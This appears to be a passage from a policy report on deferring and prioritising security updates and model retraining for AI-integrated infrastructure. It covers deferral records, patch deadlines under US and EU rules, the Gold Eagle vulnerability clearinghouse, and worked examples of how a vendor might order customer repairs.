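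An update is worth less while something else is reducing the harm. A healthy scheduler would still burst a main about once a year, at an average cost of $800 a week. For an unprotected scheduler, the update therefore saves $14,000 − $800 = $13,200 for each week it arrives earlier. With the older automation in charge, it saves only $4,700 − $800 = $3,900. If the update takes 60 hours of staff time, its value falls from $220 to $65 per hour of work, and any update worth $100 an hour now goes ahead of it. This is a sensible result as long as the protection holds. (Disconnecting an exposed system can lengthen its deadline under BOD 26-04 for the same reason.)

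But these protections can weaken over time. Someone may reconnect a server for a repair and forget to disconnect it, or the only operator who knows the manual procedure may leave. If there is a 5% chance each week that somebody reopens a connection to an isolated system, the chance that this happens at least once in ten weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The system would then be back at its original risk but still in its lower place on the update list. A weekly check would limit this error to about a week.

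The checks take time from the people who install updates. Twenty protected systems that each need two hours of checking a week occupy one full-time engineer. Measures that need constant attention, such as human approval, take far more time. An operator should count these hours in favor of the update, because staff get them back once it is finished.

A temporary measure can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The protected system drops down the update list and never reaches the top because new updates are placed above it every week. The NCSC calls this "self-established obsolescence", meaning that a device is left in a known vulnerable state because its owner chose not to update it. For products that no longer get updates, the NCSC tells owners to treat separation and network controls as temporary and set a date for replacement.

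TechTarget, by contrast, argues that separated networks and tight permissions should be a primary layer of defence rather than a fallback. The two positions are compatible, because a company can keep its networks separate permanently and still limit how long that separation can excuse a missing update.

### What a deferral record should contain

TechTarget also quotes a researcher at FortiGuard Labs, part of a security company, who wants operators to treat interim measures as formal, documented controls instead of informal workarounds. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) gives similar advice for temporary blocking rules, each of which should have an owner and a review date. A *deferral record* puts this on one page. For the pump scheduler it might read:

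| Entry | What it states | Pump scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why the update can't happen now | The new version needs ten weeks of testing |
| Measure | What protects the system, and what that costs | Older automation for six weeks, then an isolated, advisory scheduler |
| Owner | One named person with authority to act | The operations manager |
| Test | How and how often someone checks the measure | Every Monday, confirm that the scheduler can't send settings to the pumps; from week seven, also check its connections |
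| Expiry date | When the deferral ends | The last day of week ten |
| Trigger for review | What reopens the decision sooner | A forecast of hot weather, a failed test, a fault in the older automation, or too few trained staff for a shift |

"Accepted risk" or "no maintenance window" is too vague as a reason for delaying an update, because nobody can tell when it stops being true. A reason like "ten weeks of testing" has a clear end, and the company can check in week five whether the testing is half finished.

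The interim measure's expiry date needs a consequence. On that day, the update could return to the place in the queue it would have without the measure, which for the scheduler means $220 an hour instead of $65. The owner could ask for one extension, with a fresh test and a new estimate of harm. After that extension, the operations manager would have to find staff for the update, or retire the scheduler and keep the older automation.

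## Legal deadlines and coordination between operators

The water company chose its own expiry date for the pump scheduler's deferral. For some updates, the law sets the deadline instead, or at least a deadline for the operator to decide. Most of these rules come from general security practice. Of those described here, only the change plans for medical AI and the European Union's AI Act were written specifically for AI-integrated systems.

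### Electricity: 35 days to patch or plan

Companies that run North America's main power grid must follow a patch rule in the standard CIP-007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standard, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it for the United States. At least once every 35 days, a company must check which newly released security patches apply to its equipment, according to *Security Patch Management*, guidance from Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that enforce the rule. The company then has another 35 days to install each patch or to write or revise a *mitigation plan*, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018). The plan lists what the company will do about the flaw the patch fixes, and by when.

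The company can therefore take up to 69 days to install a patch released the day after one check, or to put it in a plan. The plan can run much longer. NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the next version, keeps both 35-day steps and sets no maximum length for a plan. The company must complete the plan by the date it gives unless the company's senior manager for these standards, or a delegate, approves an extension.

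FERC approved a corrected text of that version, CIP-007-7.1, in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though companies may adopt it early. Until then, CIP-007-6 applies.

The patch rule covers only systems whose failure would have a high or medium impact on the main grid, along with certain supporting equipment. It usually doesn't cover a model that controls voltage on a local distribution network. The new version also limits the duty to track patches to systems that can be updated and have a source of patches, so the duty wouldn't apply to a controller whose maker has stopped supporting it. The rule also doesn't cover drift, because a retrained model that corrects drift isn't a security patch.

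### Medical devices: duties on the manufacturer

US law makes manufacturers, rather than hospitals, mainly responsible for repairing medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that applies to sell one must give the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities. It must also supply patches on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

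The law doesn't set a number of days, but the FDA's 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends that a manufacturer tell customers about an uncontrolled risk within 30 days of learning of the flaw and fix it within 60. A manufacturer that meets both deadlines, belongs to an information-sharing group and knows of no serious injury or death from the flaw can avoid a formal report to the FDA. If a complete fix isn't possible, the manufacturer can use interim protections that reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

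Retraining a model can require a new FDA review, because one is normally needed for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under FDA guidance for AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release an update without applying again if it stays within the plan and passes the plan's tests.

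This would help the example hospital whose brain-scan model got worse after a new scanner arrived. If the manufacturer's plan covered retraining for new scanners, the hospital could have the repaired model as soon as it passed the tests. If the plan didn't cover this, the manufacturer might have to apply again. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers.

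### Finance and federal cloud services

British financial firms have no fixed patch deadline. In May 2026 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on the most capable AI models. They judge that these models can already outperform a skilled human attacker. They want firms to triage and repair vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate, while limiting the operational risks of doing so. They also want firms to consider products that are no longer supported when deciding what to invest in.

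The statement isn't intended to create new expectations, and it makes no special provision for updates that a firm can't install. For those updates, the UK's existing operational-resilience rules matter more. They require banks, insurers and certain other firms to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and to stay within it. A bank can therefore break the rules through a botched update as well as a successful attack.

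New York's Department of Financial Services recommends that firms review whether their repair timelines are still fast enough, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The department, too, lets each firm set the number of days.

US federal cloud services have firmer deadlines. FedRAMP, the programme that approves them, announced in June that its new vulnerability rules would become mandatory on 7 December 2026, nearly six months earlier than planned. A provider that isn't ready can keep its approval until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, with notice to every agency. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the approval.

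Under the rules, providers must meet the deadlines in BOD 26-04 for known exploited vulnerabilities unless they have a valid technical reason not to. The rules are stricter than the directive in requiring a provider to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. They are more flexible about repair, because a provider doesn't have to remove a flaw completely if it reduces the risk until the flaw is no longer automatable or reachable from the internet.

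These rules bind cloud providers, not the power companies that might use the same services. But a private operator that rents a model from an approved service may still get faster repairs if the provider maintains one version for all its customers.

### Three European laws

The European Union regulates the product, the operator and the AI-integrated system under separate laws.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Clock | When an update is impossible |
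|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, with exceptions that include medical devices | Fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates | Report an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours and give details within 72, since 11 September 2026; duty to fix from 11 December 2027 | Tell users how they can reduce the risk |
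| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health and transport | Manage security risks, including vulnerabilities, in proportion to the danger | No EU-wide patch deadline; report a significant incident within 24 hours, with details within 72 | Depends on national law and the measures the operator can justify |
| AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | Manage risks, test, keep logs and provide human oversight | Originally from 2 August 2026; EU lawmakers have moved to postpone this to 2 December 2027 | Withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply |

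An operator should confirm the AI Act date in the amended law before planning around it, because the postponement came late.

The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to report an actively exploited vulnerability, but does not require them to fix it in that time. They must send the report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. For a water company, that notice may be the first sign that its supplier's product is under attack, but it can arrive well before a patch.

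NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country writes its own version into law, and operators have to check the version that applies to them. A 2024 EU regulation sets more detailed NIS2 rules for cloud companies and some other digital providers. These companies may skip a patch if its disadvantages outweigh its security benefits and they document their reasons. Banks and insurers mainly follow a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

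It's unclear which models the AI Act covers. Its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a model that controls pumps and can burst a water main. But the Act's introductory notes describe safety components as ones that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. The company should get a legal opinion long before the Act's duties begin, because adding the required logs and tests could take months.

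### When the nearest deadline is not the greatest risk

CIP-007 sets the same 35-day deadline for every applicable security patch, whatever it fixes. A column on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, criticizes the rule for not letting companies skip patches that remove little or no risk. Staff therefore spend time on these patches that they could spend on more dangerous flaws the rule doesn't cover.

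Suppose the electricity company has 100 engineer-hours a month, and 30 low-risk patches fall due. Installing them would take six hours each, or 180 hours. Writing a separate mitigation plan for each would take one hour, or 30 hours. But the rule also lets the company revise an existing plan. If it keeps one plan for all patches that await the next outage, adding 30 entries might take five hours. This would meet its legal duty and leave 95 hours for the updates that prevent the most harm.

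The plan has to include measures that reduce risk before the update, as well as dates. A company that writes only "wait for the outage" has recorded a delay without reducing the risk during it.

Legal deadlines can also be far too late. A flaw in an internet-facing system may need a patch within days, while CIP-007 allows more than two months. FedRAMP tells providers that its time limits are maximums and that they should repair vulnerabilities much faster. If an operator schedules every update for the last legal day, its most dangerous systems will stay vulnerable the longest relative to how quickly attackers move.

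The same staff must also meet other deadlines for work that doesn't repair anything. US agencies had to submit plans for keeping security logs by 18 November 2026, must apply BOD 26-04 in full from 7 December, and must reach the first level of a new logging standard by 18 December, according to Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements*. Nozomi, which sells monitoring products for industrial equipment, recommends running the work as one programme. That may reduce duplicated effort, but engineers still can't test patches while they are writing logging plans.

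Approval rules create the opposite conflict because they delay urgent updates. In the hospital example, working without the scan model caused 0.2 harmful events a week, compared with 0.1 for a healthy model. A 13-week review would therefore lead to about 1.3 extra harmful events. Suppose a bad retrained model would cause 0.4 events a week and go unnoticed for a year. That would be 0.3 × 52 = 15.6 more events than with a good model. A review that was certain to catch the bad model would be worth the delay if the chance of a bad model were above roughly 8% (1.3 ÷ 15.6). A tested, pre-approved plan can reduce both the delay and the chance of a bad model.

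The AI Act has a similar rule. A *substantial modification* to a high-risk system requires a new compliance assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. Providers of critical infrastructure systems generally do this assessment themselves, so the delay depends on their staff rather than a regulator's queue. A utility that buys such a system should ask which kinds of retraining the first assessment covers.

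A legal duty is a limit in the allocation calculation, like the limit on unacceptable risk. The lawful way to meet it that uses the fewest resources may be a mitigation plan or disconnection. If no plan satisfies every duty, the operator should tell the regulator before the deadline and show what it has done instead.

### Fixed dates or discretion

The main argument for fixed dates is that operators don't bear all the harm they cause. In the earlier example of a 12-hour power cut, the company lost only $36,000, a twentieth of the public's loss, so it would refuse to spend $50,000 on prevention if it considered only its own losses. A legal deadline removes that choice and also helps engineers who have asked for more staff and been turned down.

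An inspector can also check a date more easily than a risk estimate. An inspector would need specialist knowledge to dispute a company's claim that a flaw has a 0.1% chance of exploitation, but not to see that a 35-day deadline has passed.

But a deadline without consequences may not change much. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA's earlier directive on known exploited vulnerabilities didn't penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. From March 2027, FedRAMP's threat to revoke approvals will be a better test of enforcement. Even high compliance won't show that fixed deadlines prevent successful attacks, and nobody appears to have measured how many they prevent.

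The case for giving operators discretion is that their systems differ. A fixed deadline can't reflect whether a pump has a spare or whether a heatwave will arrive next week. A company that rushes an untested update to avoid a fine may cause the outage that the rule was meant to prevent.

People outside the company must also be able to see how it uses its discretion. FERC (2026) raised this concern about another part of the new grid standards. Under the older standards, a company has to apply for an exception where compliance isn't technically feasible. The new ones excuse equipment that can't perform a required action, and the company itself decides whether the exception applies and what to do instead. FERC approved the new standards without requiring companies to get permission before using the exception. But it ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require companies to report each use and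 submit combined figures to FERC every year.

The patch requirement doesn't contain this exception, but its mitigation plans have much the same weakness because a company's own manager can extend them. A better rule would probably set a short, fixed deadline for the few flaws that attackers are already using on exposed systems. For other flaws, it would set a deadline for deciding what to do and require the company to report repeated extensions. An operator could then protect a pump by other means for ten weeks while it tested an update, but it would have to report the extensions if the delay stretched to three years.

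### One vendor with many customers

A ranking that works for each operator individually can still fail when all the operators need the same people. If a pump-control vendor has four field engineers and 60 customers rank its update first, 56 of them may have to wait, even if the vendor sends only one engineer to each site.

Where customers can download and install a patch themselves, the vendor should normally release it to everyone at once. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so a staggered release endangers the customers who get the patch last. The vendor has to ration only scarce services, such as site visits and help with testing.

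Operators can also share the testing. Suppose ten utilities run the same product, and each would need 40 hours to test an update. If 30 of those hours cover behaviour common to every site, one team can do that part for all ten, and each utility needs only ten more hours to test its own equipment. The total falls from 400 hours to 130. The first utility to install the update takes on more risk than the others, so the others could lend it staff for the night of the installation, or the utilities could take turns going first.

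Neighbouring operators shouldn't all install the update on the same night. If a pumping station has eight hours of stored water, the water company can get through a short power cut, but not if its pumps are also recovering from a failed update. The power and water companies need to exchange maintenance dates even if they share no software.

The US electricity industry already coordinates some of this through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). Ball (2025) testified to a House of Representatives committee that the centre keeps watch around the clock and works with the gas, oil and water industries. Companies share information voluntarily, and the centre is separate from NERC's enforcement staff so that companies will trust it. Otherwise, a company might hesitate to admit, for example, that 40 of its sites still ran an unpatched product.

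### What Gold Eagle does

Gold Eagle, which the US government launched on 14 July 2026, is meant to coordinate repairs across sectors. Its legal basis is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June. The order told the Treasury, with CISA and the National Security Agency among others, to form a clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It has three tasks:

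- coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that participants don't duplicate each other's scans
- find vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real
- coordinate and rank repairs and the distribution of patches.

According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle had begun to collect and rank vulnerabilities from several industries by its launch. The announcement does not give the number of vulnerabilities handled or of repairs that followed.

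CISA later described Gold Eagle more narrowly. The program takes in reports of vulnerabilities found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet CISA's standards become cases in VINCE, the system CISA already uses to work with vendors before a flaw becomes public. Removing duplicates could save vendors a lot of time, because if 50 researchers with similar AI tools report the same flaw, the vendor's engineers need to investigate it only once.

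Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix vulnerabilities. At the launch, SC Media reported in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) that the government hadn't specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations set priorities.

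It also depends on whether companies are willing to share information about flaws that have no fix yet. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, said the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that report flaws. A 2015 law shields some information sharing from lawsuits and competition law, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. In early September, Wiley Rein advised companies to consider whether contracts could provide similar protection.

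A vendor can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows the agency to publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact a vendor that doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, even if no patch exists. Operators then learn of the danger at the same time as attackers. Advance warning from Gold Eagle would help the most exposed operators, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

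Neither the executive order nor the launch announcement contains a rule for deciding which operator gets help first. The programme ranks flaws, but operators who share a vendor still have to decide among themselves what order to go in.

### Who should be served first

In an example with invented figures, a vendor can send engineers to one site a week, and three customers are waiting for the same update. Expected harm is the number of people affected, multiplied by the weekly chance of a failure and the hours it would last.

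| Customer | People affected | Weekly chance of failure | Length of outage | Expected person-hours lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City water company | 500,000 | 0.5% | 4 hours | 10,000 |
| Regional power company | 60,000 | 1% | 12 hours | 7,200 |
| Small-town water utility | 8,000 | 3% | 72 hours | 17,280 |

The town has a greater expected loss than the city, because the town's system is more likely to fail and its staff would need three days to restore the service. The vendor might still start with the city, its largest customer.

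The power company's figure is also incomplete. One of its customers is a pumping station that supplies 100,000 people and has eight hours of stored water. A 12-hour power cut would leave those people without water for four hours, which adds 0.01 × 100,000 × 4 = 4,000 person-hours a week. That raises the power company's total to 11,200, which is more than the city's.

If each customer remains at risk until the end of the week in which the engineers visit, visiting the town first, then the power company, then the city results in a loss of 17,280 × 1 + 11,200 × 2 + 10,000 × 3 = 69,680 person-hours. Visiting the customers from largest to smallest results in a loss of 84,240. The first order reduces the harm by 17% with the same number of engineers.

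Person-hours can't settle every case, because four hours without water is an inconvenience in most homes but an emergency in a dialysis clinic. The rule that puts any credible risk of death first therefore applies here too. Because customers supply the figures themselves, a sector body could ask them all the same checkable questions, such as when they last ran a shift by hand.

A harder objection is that this method rewards neglect. The town may have a 3% chance of failure because it never disconnected its controllers from the internet, while the city paid for good protection and now has to wait. Putting the town last would mainly punish residents who had no say. The vendor could instead help the town first on condition that it disconnects its controllers that day. That might cut the town's risk so much that the vendor should visit the power company first.

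A similar question is who should get early access to AI models. The June executive order provides for a voluntary framework in which the government and developers choose "trusted partners" to use powerful new models before general release, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A large bank with early access can search its own software for flaws before attackers have the same tool. A small utility probably couldn't use the model without help, so giving access to a vendor that supplies hundreds of them might protect more people.

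### Utilities with almost no staff

Security laws generally place the fewest requirements on small operators. NIS2 leaves out most small organisations, and CIP-007's patch rule doesn't apply to low-impact grid systems. Soo Jin Kim, a vice president at NERC, told the American Public Power Association that a growing share of operational technology plays a critical role in the grid but isn't covered by the stricter standards. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans, but it sets no patch deadline. Braham, the Minnesota town whose treatment plant stopped in the July attacks, is too small for the Act to cover.

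Extending the rules costs money that small operators may not have. When FERC approved stronger protections for low-impact grid systems in March 2026, it estimated that each of 406 small companies would pay $33,938, which it didn't consider a significant economic impact. Almost $15,000 of that is for three years of paperwork, and a utility with one part-time engineer may find it harder to spare the hours than the money.

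The June executive order instead directs CISA to make security tools easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, including access to powerful AI models where appropriate. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information could be particularly valuable to small operators that can't find new vulnerabilities themselves. But these operators also lack the staff to act on the information, and a utility with six engineer-hours a week can't work through a list of 200 flaws, even if the list is well ranked.

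Such a utility needs to make fewer decisions as well as better ones. It can spend its first hours taking controllers off the internet and turning on automatic updates for office computers. Its contracts can require each supplier to identify the updates that apply to the utility's equipment, test them, and install them during agreed hours. The engineer can then spend the remaining time checking the suppliers' work and practising manual operation.

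Five small towns could also share one full-time engineer, which would give each town eight hours a week. If one flaw affected all five, they would face the vendor's problem on a smaller scale. They should agree in writing beforehand on the order of visits and on what each town will disconnect while it waits.
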